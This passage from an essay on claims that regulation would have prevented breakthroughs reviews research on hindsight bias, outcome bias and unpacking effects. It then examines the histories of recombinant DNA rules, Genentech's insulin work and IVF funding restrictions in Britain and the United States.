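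Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average. Those who read that the British had won gave it 57 per cent, and those who read that the Gurkhas had won gave it 30. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, with 80 to 100 students in each. Telling students an outcome raised the probability they gave it in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Only 2 per cent of the students told an outcome called it certain.

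This might be ordinary learning from the outcome, which the probability of necessity also calls for. Fischhoff's next two experiments are more telling because the students had to set the outcome aside. He asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing what happened, but their estimates for the named outcome were still 9.2 points higher than the uninformed group's. Another 94 students guessed the answers of students elsewhere who had not known the outcome. Of these 94, those who knew the outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not.

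People also misremember their own forecasts. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their answers. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that had not.

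Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) pooled the later research in *The hindsight bias*, as did Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) repeated both the experiment in which students had to ignore the outcome and a 1977 experiment by Paul Slovic and Fischhoff on how predictable scientific results seem to people who have seen them. Seda and colleagues (2025) tried the first of these experiments in Brazil, in *Hindsight Bias*. The table gives the size of the effect as *d*, the gap between the two groups' averages in standard deviations.

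| Source | Evidence | Effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Christensen-Szalanski and Willham | 122 studies | about 0.35, converted from a correlation of 0.17 |
| Guilbault and colleagues | 95 studies | 0.39 |
| Chen and colleagues | 890 people, ignoring the outcome | 0.60 |
| Chen and colleagues | 608 people, scientific results | 0.40 |
| Seda and colleagues | 431 people, ignoring the outcome | 0.12 |

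An effect of 0.39 means that the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65 per cent of those who do not. This bias is modest, and the Brazilian team found no significant difference between its main groups. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a replication database, lists two failed replications of the 1975 paper and one successful one. The two failures have very similar titles and may rest on the same data, so they should probably count as one.

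The average may also be too high for prevention claims, because a breakthrough is a real event with a good outcome. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real-world events than for general-knowledge questions, and for good or bad outcomes than for neutral ones. But Fischhoff's students had known the result for only a few minutes, and people who have used the internet for decades may find other histories harder to imagine.

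Hindsight can make a prevention claim seem more or less plausible. If the breakthrough looks almost inevitable, people will think it would have come despite the rule. But hindsight also changes which facts seem to matter. The Gurkha passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read that the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.3 among students who weren't told the outcome and 4.1 among those who read that the Gurkhas had won. Similarly, someone who knows that the internet boomed may give too much weight to the light regulation that came before it, and so think any stricter rule would have stopped the boom. When the claim is instead that a rule would have prevented a harm, hindsight makes the harm look foreseeable and the officials who failed to prevent it look negligent.

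### Judging a decision by its result

People who claim that a rule would have prevented a breakthrough usually also judge a decision, for instance that Washington was wise to leave the internet alone. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether people can judge a decision separately from its result. In their first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case a physician decided on a bypass operation for a man of 55. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. The students gave the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had the same information in both versions.

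Seven of the last eight students said afterwards that outcomes should not count, and those seven showed the bias anyway.

The third experiment is closer to a prevention claim, because it included what would have happened if someone had chosen differently. Forty students rated choices between gambles on a scale from −30 to 30. In one case, a man chose $200 over an 80 per cent chance of $300. The students rated his choice at 15.1 when they learned that the gamble would have paid nothing, and at 9.3 when it would have paid $300. Similarly, a regulator's refusal to permit a risky technology will look worse to anyone who believes that the technology would have succeeded, even if the odds at the time were poor.

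Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. Participants rated the physician's decision at 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, an effect of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient had made the decision himself, the effect was 0.77. Both effects are larger than in the original study, although the designs differ, so the comparison is rough. Unlike the students in 1988, most participants said that one should take the outcome into account. Among the 44 who said one should not, the effect was still 0.64. Because no group judged the decision without knowing the outcome, the experiment cannot show whether success raised the ratings or death lowered them.

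Outcome bias has held up better than hindsight bias, although Aiyer and colleagues tested only one scenario. Outcome bias may explain why people disagree so sharply about the hands-off internet policy of the 1990s. Cruz judges the policy by the technology boom, while people who want stricter AI rules judge it by the later effects of social media.

Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome is informative about a decision when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, and that people can learn the odds from the outcomes of a series of similar decisions. One success under light regulation is therefore weaker evidence about the policy than the record of many technologies, including failures.

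### Detailed alternatives

Experts' theories affect which alternative histories they accept. Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, asked professional observers of world politics about moments when history supposedly came close to going another way. They tended to reject a close call if it threatened their preferred explanation of the past, and to accept one if it excused their own failed forecast. These tendencies were strongest among those who most liked simple, settled explanations. An economist who credits light regulation for an industry's success might reject the suggestion that the industry nearly failed for other reasons, but readily accept that some bill nearly killed it.

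In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Tetlock and Lebow again found that experts who were committed to a general law of politics tended to reject close calls that challenged it. They also ran an experiment in which experts estimated, for successive points in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the probability that the crisis would end peacefully and the probability that it would end in more violence. The two should add up to 100 per cent, and they came to only slightly more. But when experts rated six specific kinds of violent ending separately, those six probabilities plus the probability of peace came to well over 100 per cent. An experiment on how the West came to dominate the world had a similar result.

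People often judge an event more probable when someone spells out the ways it could happen, which psychologists call the unpacking effect. The usual explanation is support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994. It holds that people judge an event's probability from its description, and a general description does not bring every case to mind. Physicians who read short case histories, for example, tended to discount diagnoses that the question did not list.

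Suppose a senator thinks a breakthrough would have had an 80 per cent chance of surviving a licensing law. A lobbyist then asks about four ways the law could have stopped it: slow inspectors, nervous investors, lawsuits and stricter state laws. The senator gives each a 10 per cent chance of being the thing that stopped it. Those add up to a 40 per cent chance of prevention, which contradicts the first estimate. An opponent could raise the senator's estimate of survival in the same way, by asking separately about foreign laboratories, exempt universities, rival methods and a later repeal. Neither the lobbyist nor the opponent is being dishonest, and the inconsistency does not show which estimate is wrong.

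The effect depends on which examples are listed. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) found that listing typical examples made no difference to the estimate and listing unusual ones lowered it. In a related experiment, students thought death from a natural cause was more likely than death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause", though the two mean the same thing. *Diversity Effects in Probability Judgment* suggests that people may think about the listed examples instead of the ones they would have thought of themselves. Listing far-fetched ways a rule might have stopped a breakthrough could therefore make prevention seem less likely. *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026) still calls the unpacking effect robust. In its first study, on travel, unpacking raised people's estimates of carbon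 emissions but had no direct effect on switching, so changing a legislator's estimate might not change their vote.

A detailed story can also seem more likely than a general claim that includes it. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, whose history suggested an interest in social justice, and found that people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Gilad Feldman's group in Hong Kong repeated the test with 1,032 people. They made the same error about Linda but not about James, who was described in a second profile, so the error depends on the story. It could also make a vivid account of a hostile senator, a frightened investor and a closed laboratory seem more likely than the plain statement that the rule would have stopped the work.

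### What reduces the errors

In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concluded that telling people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect. He thought that helping them reconstruct how things looked beforehand might work. For a prevention claim, that means finding out what scientists, investors and officials expected before anyone knew the result, preferably from what they wrote at the time.

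The other promising method is to make people consider different outcomes before they judge. According to Munnich, Hoffmann and colleagues, several researchers have neutralised hindsight bias this way, though it is less clear whether people keep considering alternatives without a prompt. But when Guilbault and colleagues pooled the evidence, they found that studies which tried to reduce the bias did not get smaller effects than others. Those studies may have tested both useful and useless techniques, and considering alternatives could be a useful one, though the evidence for it comes from individual experiments.

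General training in avoiding cognitive biases helps a little. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. Training reduced errors by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias, and it is uncertain whether the benefit lasts outside the classroom.

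Tetlock and Lebow's results suggest how to list possible outcomes without inflating the probability of one side. Before hearing an account of how the rule would have stopped the breakthrough, a legislator can write down the main ways the breakthrough could have survived and the main ways it could have failed. The two lists should be about equally detailed, and no two entries should overlap. The legislator then gives each entry a probability, with all the entries totalling 100 per cent, and adds up the probabilities on the survival list to get the chance that the breakthrough would have survived.

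Earlier studies found that people think an outcome less likely after seeing the probability of every route to it. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) found that a small group who gave extremely low answers accounted for much of that effect. Someone who reads that a breakthrough had five routes to survival, each with a 15 per cent chance, may remember only that each was unlikely, so it is important to add the chances on paper. If no two of the routes could have happened together, the chance of survival was 75 per cent.

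## Recombinant DNA: what the documents show

The scientists who first spliced genes left letters, laboratory notebooks and committee minutes, and some later gave sworn testimony. They wrote many of these documents before anyone knew how the field would turn out. The rules were real, unlike the imagined cap on chip speed and the licence for home computers, and researchers in the 1970s had to decide how to respond to them.

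Gene splicing joins DNA from different organisms to make recombinant DNA. One enzyme cuts both pieces at the same short sequence, leaving ends that stick together, and another seals the join. Researchers usually put the gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. A plasmid used to carry a gene is called a vector. A bacterium that takes up the plasmid passes the gene to all its descendants, which together form a clone. If the bacteria can also read the gene, they make its protein. At the time, people with diabetes injected insulin from pigs and cattle, and bacteria that made human insulin were an obvious goal.

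| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1974 | Eleven leading biologists ask colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments |
| February 1975 | A conference at Asilomar, California, replaces the pause with safety precautions |
| June 1976 | The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, issues guidelines |
| July 1976 | Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, suspends the riskier experiments |
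| February 1977 | Cambridge lifts its moratorium |
| Late 1978 | The NIH begins to relax the guidelines |
| October 1982 | The FDA approves human insulin made by bacteria |

### An abandoned experiment

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in animals, into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, who taught her on a summer course, feared that the bacteria might spread a cancer gene among people and telephoned Berg to object. Mertz gave up the plan, and that winter Berg suspended the work.

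*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces what followed, using interviews and Stanford's patent files. In 1972 Mertz and a colleague found a much easier way to splice DNA. By June she had used it to make hybrids of the virus and a plasmid that could in theory have multiplied in bacteria, but she sterilised them without testing whether they would. In March 1973 Stanley Cohen, whose department was down the hallway, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), used her technique to clone spliced DNA from bacterial plasmids. By October they had cloned frog DNA with John Morrow, another of Berg's students.

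No rule yet existed, so Berg's laboratory was acting on its own judgement. Mertz held off, and somebody else made the breakthrough nine months after she could have attempted it. Her restraint moved the work from a tumour virus to bacterial plasmids and changed who got the credit.

It also affected who got the patent. Stanford applied for one on behalf of Cohen and Boyer in November 1974, during a pause that both men had publicly supported. Morrow and another co-author refused to sign away their claims as inventors. Stanford defended the patent partly on safety grounds, and Cohen told a meeting in 1976 that the university would require companies to follow the NIH guidelines as a condition of a licence, which would have extended the guidelines to firms they did not otherwise bind. Yi finds little evidence that this condition worked in the commercial races that followed.

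### From a pause to a set of rules

The 1974 letter asked researchers to put off only two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria resistance to drugs they did not already resist, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to plasmids. The letter advised caution with ordinary animal DNA but did not ask anyone to stop working with it. The pause lasted seven months and reached industry as well as universities. Irving Johnson, who directed research at the drug company Eli Lilly, later wrote that work stopped until after Asilomar, "including work in my own organization".

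At an earlier meeting in 1973, Francis Black of Yale said that precautions would delay the control of cancer. He said that five or ten deaths might be a small loss compared with the lives that faster research would save.

The roughly 150 people at Asilomar agreed to match precautions to risk. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed one like those used for the deadliest viruses. Biological containment meant using weakened bacteria and vectors that were unlikely to spread. On the day the conference ended, the NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee adopted the conference's statement as interim rules, and the formal guidelines followed 16 months later. They applied to NIH-funded research. Private laboratories could legally ignore them, though the physician and policy scholar Robert Cook-Deegan reports in *Do Research Moratoria Work?* (1997) that these laboratories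 followed them voluntarily.

Cambridge went further than the NIH. Its city council suspended experiments at the two highest containment levels for seven months while a committee of citizens studied the risks. Because of the moratorium, Lydia Villa-Komaroff, a young Harvard researcher, moved her cloning work to Cold Spring Harbor in New York for about a year. She returned after the moratorium ended, and in 1978 a Harvard team reported, in a paper with her as first author, that bacteria had made rat insulin.

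### The race for insulin

The UCSF team was the first to clone an insulin gene, using rat DNA. Under the guidelines, researchers could put mammalian DNA only into vectors that the NIH had certified, and by January 1977 it had certified just two. William Rutter, head of the biochemistry department, testified that his colleagues delayed their research while they waited for a better one. They wanted pBR322, a plasmid that two researchers in Boyer's laboratory had designed to make cloning simpler.

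Boyer asked the NIH to approve pBR322 in December 1976. In mid-January the advisory committee approved it provisionally but wanted more data before the director certified it. Boyer telephoned the news from Miami, and it reached Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the United States for six months. Ullrich did not know that approval and certification were different, and began work. He learned of the difference at a laboratory meeting on 4 February but continued to study the clones he had. By 2 March he had confirmed that one of them contained the rat insulin gene. On 19 March, after Rutter had spoken informally to a deputy director of the NIH, Ullrich destroyed the bacteria.

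The NIH certified another vector, pMB9, on 18 April. On 9 May the team submitted a paper reporting that it had cloned the gene in pMB9. If Ullrich repeated the experiment as described, the guidelines delayed the result by about ten weeks.

The courts had to decide whether he did, because the University of California held a patent on the work and was in litigation with Lilly. In 1995 a federal judge found that the published data came from the forbidden plasmid. Ullrich's notebook recorded DNA fragments that started and stopped at the same points as those in the paper, and several of these matches would have been very unlikely in a new experiment. The judge also relied on registered letters from March 1977 in which Rutter and his colleague Howard Goodman told each other that they had kept the cloned DNA. Walter Gilbert, the expert who compared the fragments, was not neutral because he led the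 rival Harvard team, but Ullrich himself agreed that one match was highly unlikely to be chance. In 1997 an appeals court reversed the ruling that the university's conduct had made the patent unenforceable, though it found important claims in the patent invalid for a different reason.

If the judge was right about the data, the rule delayed the announcement by some weeks, and the result came from the experiment that violated the rule. The rule also did little for safety in this case. Tests in May 1977 showed that pBR322, in weakened bacteria, was among the safest systems available, but the NIH did not certify it until 7 July, seven months after Boyer's request. Cook-Deegan describes pMB9 as inferior and less safe, so for almost three months the rule steered researchers towards the riskier of the two plasmids.

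The Harvard team hoped to clone the human insulin gene. The guidelines required a P4 laboratory for that, and few existed, so in September 1978 the researchers moved the work to Porton Down, a British government centre for research on dangerous microbes. The clones they brought home contained rat insulin, apparently because rat DNA had contaminated the human material. Yi writes that Gilbert's company, Biogen, "was limited to cloning rat genes" in Britain, which makes it sound as if the rule forbade cloning human ones. Contamination spoiled the result, though the rule may have made a mistake more likely by sending the team to an unfamiliar laboratory.

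### Why Genentech used chemically made DNA

Boyer and Robert Swanson, a venture capitalist, founded Genentech in April 1976. On 6 September 1978 the company announced that bacteria had made human insulin. Its partners at City of Hope, a hospital and research centre near Los Angeles, had built the gene chemically from the known order of the amino acids in the protein. The strict rules for animal and human DNA reflected a fear that unknown genes, especially from viruses, might come along with the one researchers wanted. Chemically made DNA contained no unknown genes, so the team didn't need a P4 laboratory.

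Yi argues that the rules caused this choice. In his account, Boyer saw other projects run into trouble over regulatory breaches and did not want to work in a P4 laboratory, so in February 1977 he arranged for Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura at City of Hope to make an artificial insulin gene. Yi cites Riggs, who said that the controversy over recombinant DNA "actually influenced a change in the plan".

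The quotation comes from a 2005 oral history interview, in which Riggs gave a different reason for using synthetic DNA. He and Itakura had originally wanted it for an unrelated study of how a protein binds to DNA. In the summer of 1975 they began to discuss what to make next. They settled on the hormone somatostatin because it has only 14 amino acids and an existing test could detect tiny amounts of it. Riggs thought a gene they designed would have an advantage over a copy of the human one. Several three-letter DNA sequences can specify the same amino acid, and they could choose those that bacteria use most.

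Boyer then telephoned to say that a businessman friend could raise money for insulin. Riggs replied that he was already writing a grant proposal for somatostatin and that they should do somatostatin first. City of Hope and the University of California both signed contracts with Genentech dated 1 August 1976, five months before Ullrich started work with pBR322, so his breach cannot explain why Genentech chose synthetic DNA.

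The "change in the plan" was a different decision. The first design would have made bacteria produce working somatostatin. Riggs realised that adding a stretch of extra protein would make the hormone inactive inside the bacteria, and that chemists could cut the extra piece off later. He said the idea came partly from the controversy and partly from a problem with the DNA the team planned to use. The extra protein also turned out to protect the hormone, which bacteria destroyed when the extra piece was short but not when the team attached the hormone to the end of a much larger protein. Concern about safety thus contributed to a method that Genentech needed for its success.

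Boyer's reasons are less well documented. The interim rules from Asilomar were already in force when he called Riggs, and he may well have liked synthetic DNA because it avoided them. Riggs could speak only for himself, almost thirty years later, and he was often unsure of dates. The contracts are dated, so their timing doesn't depend on his memory.

The guidelines probably affected Genentech mainly by slowing its rivals. Researchers who worked with natural human DNA needed scarce laboratories, while Genentech could continue without them. Yi concludes that without Asilomar the outcome of the race "might have been different", which is reasonable if the outcome means who won. But the Harvard and UCSF teams wanted to clone the same gene, and the guidelines hindered them more. Without the rules, human insulin from bacteria would have been more likely to arrive by 1978, perhaps from someone else.

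The synthetic route came closest to being stopped when the NIH turned down Riggs and Itakura's grant proposal, for reasons unrelated to safety. The NIH rejected it partly because reviewers thought the work could not be done in three years, and Riggs remembered one comment that it seemed "just an intellectual exercise". Genentech funded the work, and they published their success in December 1977. Riggs thought that without the company's money they might have tried on a smaller scale and would probably have failed.

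### Why researchers mostly obeyed

Cook-Deegan wrote his paper for a presidential commission that was considering limits on human cloning. He knew of no breach of the 1974–75 pause and only two breaches of the NIH guidelines. One was Ullrich's, which was accidental at first. In the other, which was deliberate, Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease in July 1980, one in Israel and one in Italy. He had told colleagues and both patients that he would not. The next day his university's review board rejected his proposal. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants.

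Harvard's Charles Thomas faced a similar accusation after calling the dangers of recombinant DNA imaginary. Investigators found that his paperwork was incomplete but that his laboratory had followed the rules. The NIH still held up his recombinant DNA grants for five months, so the guidelines delayed work that had complied with them.

These counts include only the breaches that became known. The UCSF episode became known six months later, when a reporter for *Science* heard about it. A writer who spent 95 days in Boyer's laboratory thought that among its competitive young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Some smaller breaches may never have become known outside the laboratory.

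According to Cook-Deegan, most researchers complied at first because they were worried about the hazard, and later because they understood that after a scandal they could lose public trust and perhaps their freedom to do research. He adds that the guidelines changed as knowledge improved, and that the scientists who had to follow them thought them reasonable. He thinks researchers would have broken the rules more often if the guidelines had been more burdensome or less flexible.

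It is risky to infer from compliance with a mild rule that people would have complied with a harsh one. For example, someone might claim that a ten-year ban on gene splicing would have prevented human insulin, and cite scientists' compliance with the pause in 1975 as evidence that they would have obeyed the ban. But those scientists expected the pause to be short. Under a long ban, especially after the danger began to look small, some would have had strong reasons to go abroad or work in secret.

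### Did regulators nearly kill biotechnology?

In *Regulators almost killed biotech before it began* (2025), Trevor Klee draws on Sally Smith Hughes's history of Genentech to argue the claim in his title. He says everyone could see the advantages of human insulin from the start, but scientific bodies, the NIH and several cities tried to stop or restrict the research. By his account, large companies stayed away because regulators could easily target them, and federal rules hampered the universities. Genentech avoided both problems because it was small and paid for its experiments privately. In Klee's view, it succeeded largely by dodging regulation.

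Klee is right that people saw the promise early. In May 1974, two months before the pause, a *New York Times* article described bacteria making insulin. He also has a good case that the rules held back Genentech's university rivals. But the guidelines didn't cover private companies, and Genentech's method avoided their hardest requirement, so they can hardly have come close to killing the company.

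Klee also makes Genentech sound more independent than it was. He places its experiments in a warehouse in South San Francisco, but during the somatostatin project it had no laboratory of its own. The work took place at City of Hope and in Boyer's university laboratory, and both institutions received NIH money. The rules also did not keep every large company away. Goodman's notes, which the judge in the patent case quoted, show that he telephoned Lilly about the rat insulin clone on 9 March 1977 and met its staff five days later. Lilly signed a contract with Genentech in 1978, after the insulin success. William Young (2006), who supervised the development of recombinant insulin at Lilly, recalled dealing with the NIH guidelines and the advisory committee. The rules may have deterred other companies, but showing that would require those companies' records.

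A stronger version of Klee's argument concerns laws that Congress considered. By March 1977 Congress had two bills to regulate recombinant DNA, and 14 more followed over the next few years. According to Cook-Deegan, people at the time thought legislation was inevitable and argued only about its contents. A strict statute could have covered private companies and closed the gap that Genentech used. Whether it would have stopped the companies depends on its wording, because a law that simply applied the NIH guidelines to everyone would still have left synthetic DNA as a workaround.

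Defenders reply that the guidelines helped prevent such a law. The NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, worked to keep review flexible and to leave much of it to universities. He could tell scientists who disliked his committee that Congress was considering something worse. As the committee built a record and added members who were not scientists, the pressure for legislation eased. Cook-Deegan thinks faith in scientific self-regulation was arguably the most important reason.

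This reply is also a claim about what would have happened otherwise, and other causes could explain the same result. Scientists were increasingly convinced that the danger was low, and new evidence showed that genes move between species in nature. The first cloned genes turned attention to the benefits. In November 1977, the president of the National Academy of Sciences told a Senate subcommittee about the somatostatin result. A former president of the American Society for Microbiology also led a strong lobbying campaign. A critic can add that the alarm in Congress grew out of scientists' own warnings in 1974, so without the pause there might have been no bills to head off.

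Cook-Deegan thinks that if the breach at UCSF had become public in the spring of 1977, Congress might have passed a stricter and less flexible law, although he also sees how an honest report could have shown that self-regulation worked. He says a heavy-handed statute would have been a serious error, because the technology proved very useful and its hazards did not prove substantial. That judgement relies on evidence legislators did not have in 1977, and some of the scientists who knew most had thought the risk serious enough to stop their own work.

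### The Hoechst plant

West Germany seems to offer a clearer example of regulation blocking insulin. In 1984, two years after the FDA approved Lilly's product, the chemical company Hoechst applied for permission to build a plant in Frankfurt to make human insulin with altered bacteria. Local residents and environmental groups objected. From 1985 to 1987 the state of Hesse had a Green environment minister, Joschka Fischer, and the permits became a political issue. In November 1989 the state's highest administrative court stopped the project. The plant began production only in 1998.

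The court held that no statute expressly allowed industry to use genetic engineering, and that a technology with such possible dangers needed one. Hoechst therefore lost because Germany had too little law on the subject. American companies had been able to cite the NIH guidelines since 1976, though these were voluntary for them. Hoechst had no equivalent that satisfied the judges until the federal Genetic Engineering Act took effect in July 1990.

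The missing statute explains part of the delay, but not the eight years after 1990. Permits under the new act may have taken time, and Hoechst also had to decide whether a process from the early 1980s was still worth using. The company's files might show how much each contributed. The dispute delayed a German factory by up to 14 years and left much of the market to foreign producers. German patients could still get human insulin during that time from Lilly and from the Danish company Novo, which made it by converting pig insulin.

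### What documents can establish

Contemporary papers are most useful for showing what people knew and wanted at a particular moment. On 15 March 1977, after a telephone call to Genentech about the rat insulin clone, Goodman wrote, "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." That November, Rutter told a Senate subcommittee that commercial interests had not driven the experiments. The judge believed the notes, which also show that the guidelines affected a business decision before any official had acted on the breach.

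Such papers contain less evidence about research that never began. A chemist who chose another subject because P4 laboratories were scarce had no reason to record that decision, and a company that dropped the idea of making insulin may have noted this in one line of its minutes, or not at all. The surviving records come mainly from people who continued their research, so they may make the rules look less discouraging than they were.

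Even for the people who kept going, the total delay is uncertain. The 1974 pause lasted seven months and pBR322 waited another seven for certification, which adds up to 14 months. That could be too high, because researchers did other useful work in both periods and any one team could often use a different vector. It could also be too low, because it leaves out the time laboratories spent bringing their containment up to the required standard and the 16 months between Asilomar and the final guidelines.

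Measuring the delay would require knowing how quickly the same scientists would have worked without any rules. The pause was international, and Johnson describes restrictions, and their later relaxation, "around the world", so there is no leading country where scientists simply carried on to use as a comparison. Riggs can explain why he chose synthetic DNA, and the notebooks can show which plasmid Ullrich used, but neither is evidence of when human insulin would have reached patients if Berg and his colleagues had never written their letter.

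## IVF: comparing countries with different rules

Unlike gene splicing, in vitro fertilisation (IVF) allows a comparison between countries. In IVF, doctors collect a woman's eggs, fertilise them in a dish and place an embryo in her womb. Teams in Britain, Australia, the United States and continental Europe attempted this within a few years of each other, under different rules. If strict rules prevent breakthroughs, the strict countries should have got IVF late or not at all.

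### The grant that Britain refused

Robert Edwards was a physiologist at Cambridge and Patrick Steptoe a gynaecologist in Oldham, near Manchester. In 1969 they and Barry Bavister, a graduate student, published the first convincing evidence that human eggs could be fertilised outside the body. In February 1971 Edwards and Steptoe asked the Medical Research Council (MRC), then Britain's main funder of medical research, for five years' support. The MRC refused. They carried on with private money, and on 25 July 1978 Lesley Brown gave birth to Louise, the first child conceived by IVF.

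Johnson, Franklin and colleagues (2010), in *Why the Medical Research Council refused Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe support*, used archives to find out why the application failed. They found a good deal of early support, although Martin Johnson, who led the work, had been one of Edwards's first doctoral students and might have been expected to blame a hostile establishment. Their summary for the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, describes how the MRC offered both men posts at its new Clinical Research Centre in west London, with staffed laboratories and 20 beds. Edwards declined because he preferred Cambridge, not realising how much harder it would be to win a grant as an outsider.

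Cambridge was a poor place to propose the work because the university had no academic department of obstetrics and gynaecology and the local consultants were reportedly hostile to Steptoe. The plan was to treat patients in a large house away from any hospital, and some referees worried about their safety. Others feared that the embryos would be abnormal and wanted experiments on primates first. All but one referee cared much more about limiting births than about helping infertile couples, and several people objected to the pair's appearances in the press. Only one referee raised the moral status of the embryo, so the refusal is a weak example of moral objections blocking science.

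A refusal to fund also differs from a ban because it affects only people who need that funder's money. The MRC had no power to stop anyone else from paying for the research. If Parliament had made IVF a crime in 1971, private donations would have been no help. Edwards had come closest to facing a ban earlier in his career, when the director of the MRC's own institute in north London forbade work on human IVF there, according to *Robert Edwards* (Johnson 2011). Edwards left in 1962, spent a year in Glasgow and then moved to Cambridge, where the Ford Foundation, an American charity, paid for his research. The director's ban covered only one institute, and its main effect was that the work was done elsewhere.

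The referees' demand for primate experiments gives some idea of how long a binding rule could have delayed IVF. The first monkeys and baboons conceived by IVF were born in 1983, five years after Louise Brown. If the law had required a successful primate birth before any attempt in women, the delay might have been five years or more. It might also have been shorter, because researchers would have worked harder on primates if they had needed a result.

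### How close the work came to ending

The Independent's *How the IVF revolution nearly didn't happen* reported the archival study in July 2010, adding that without a large private donation from America, Louise Brown "may have never been born". The main donor was Lillian Lincoln Howell, a Californian heiress who insisted on anonymity. Johnson (2018), in *IVF*, puts her gifts at at least $95,000 between 1969 and 1978, or roughly £40,000 to £50,000. Edwards and Steptoe had asked the MRC for the equivalent of £3.3 million in 2010 prices. Even multiplied by ten, a generous allowance for inflation, Howell's gifts come to about 15 per cent of that. The team could manage on so little because it was cheap to run. Muriel Harris, who ran the operating theatre in Oldham, equipped it for IVF on £250 and recruited nurses who worked without pay.

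Money was one of the programme's several weak points. In the spring and early summer of 1974 Edwards was tired of the criticism and the travelling, and considered giving up. According to a friend of Jean Purdy, his laboratory assistant, he offered Purdy a choice between IVF and another project, and she firmly chose IVF. That account is second-hand, but other evidence shows how much the work depended on her. All of it stopped from July 1974 to February 1975, while her mother was dying. The Oldham programme also closed soon after Louise Brown's birth, when Steptoe retired from the National Health Service. If the team had not succeeded by then, it would have had to find new premises after ten years of unsuccessful work.

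It is quite believable that Edwards and Steptoe could have stopped work before 1978, but much less believable that the world would have gone without IVF. A group in Melbourne had reported a very brief IVF pregnancy in 1973 and was still trying. It succeeded in 1980 with some help from Edwards and Steptoe's published work, and would probably have taken longer without it. My best guess is that IVF would have been delayed by a few years.

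The MRC's refusal probably delayed the birth as well. For seven years Edwards and Purdy made a 12-hour round trip between Cambridge and Oldham. Elder and Johnson, in *The Oldham Notebooks*, count at least 282 women, 457 operations to collect eggs and 112 attempts to transfer an embryo between 1969 and 1978, which resulted in two babies. With a laboratory next to a hospital ward, the team could have made more attempts each year. But the first success also came after the team stopped using fertility drugs and collected the single egg of a natural cycle, and nobody can tell how much sooner a better-funded team would have tried that.

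The MRC reversed its position soon after the births, in its annual report for 1978–79, when two of seven pregnancies had produced healthy babies (Medical Xpress, 2010). The National Health Service still declined to take on the work, and the team opened a private clinic, Bourn Hall, in 1980.

### The American funding block

The United States restricted federal funding for IVF research through a rule meant to allow some projects. In 1974 Congress limited research on living fetuses while a national commission studied the subject. Cook-Deegan explains that the commission expected fixed rules to prove inadequate and recommended a board that could approve exceptional projects. The resulting regulations barred federal funding of human IVF unless an Ethics Advisory Board had reviewed the project.

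The Ethics Advisory Board began operating in 1977. Its 1979 report, *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer*, found some of this research acceptable and recommended changing the regulations to accommodate it. The health secretary never acted on the advice. In 1980 the government diverted the board's budget to a new presidential commission on ethics, and the board closed. Its approval was still required, so nobody could get federal money for IVF. People called this a de facto moratorium, but Cook-Deegan says it was a ban.

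Pierre Soupart, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, wanted to check whether IVF embryos had normal chromosomes, one of the safety questions critics kept raising. Scientific reviewers at the NIH approved his proposal, and the board judged such work acceptable. The rule covered his work and he complied with it, but he died in 1981 without receiving the money.

Later decisions kept the block in place or changed it. Otis Bowen, health secretary under President Reagan, planned to create a new board but left office just before signing its charter. Congress lifted the restrictions in 1993. In December 1994 President Clinton ruled out federal money for creating embryos for research. Congress then passed the Dickey-Wicker amendment, which bars NIH funding both for creating embryos for research and for research that destroys them. Congress has renewed the amendment in its spending laws ever since.

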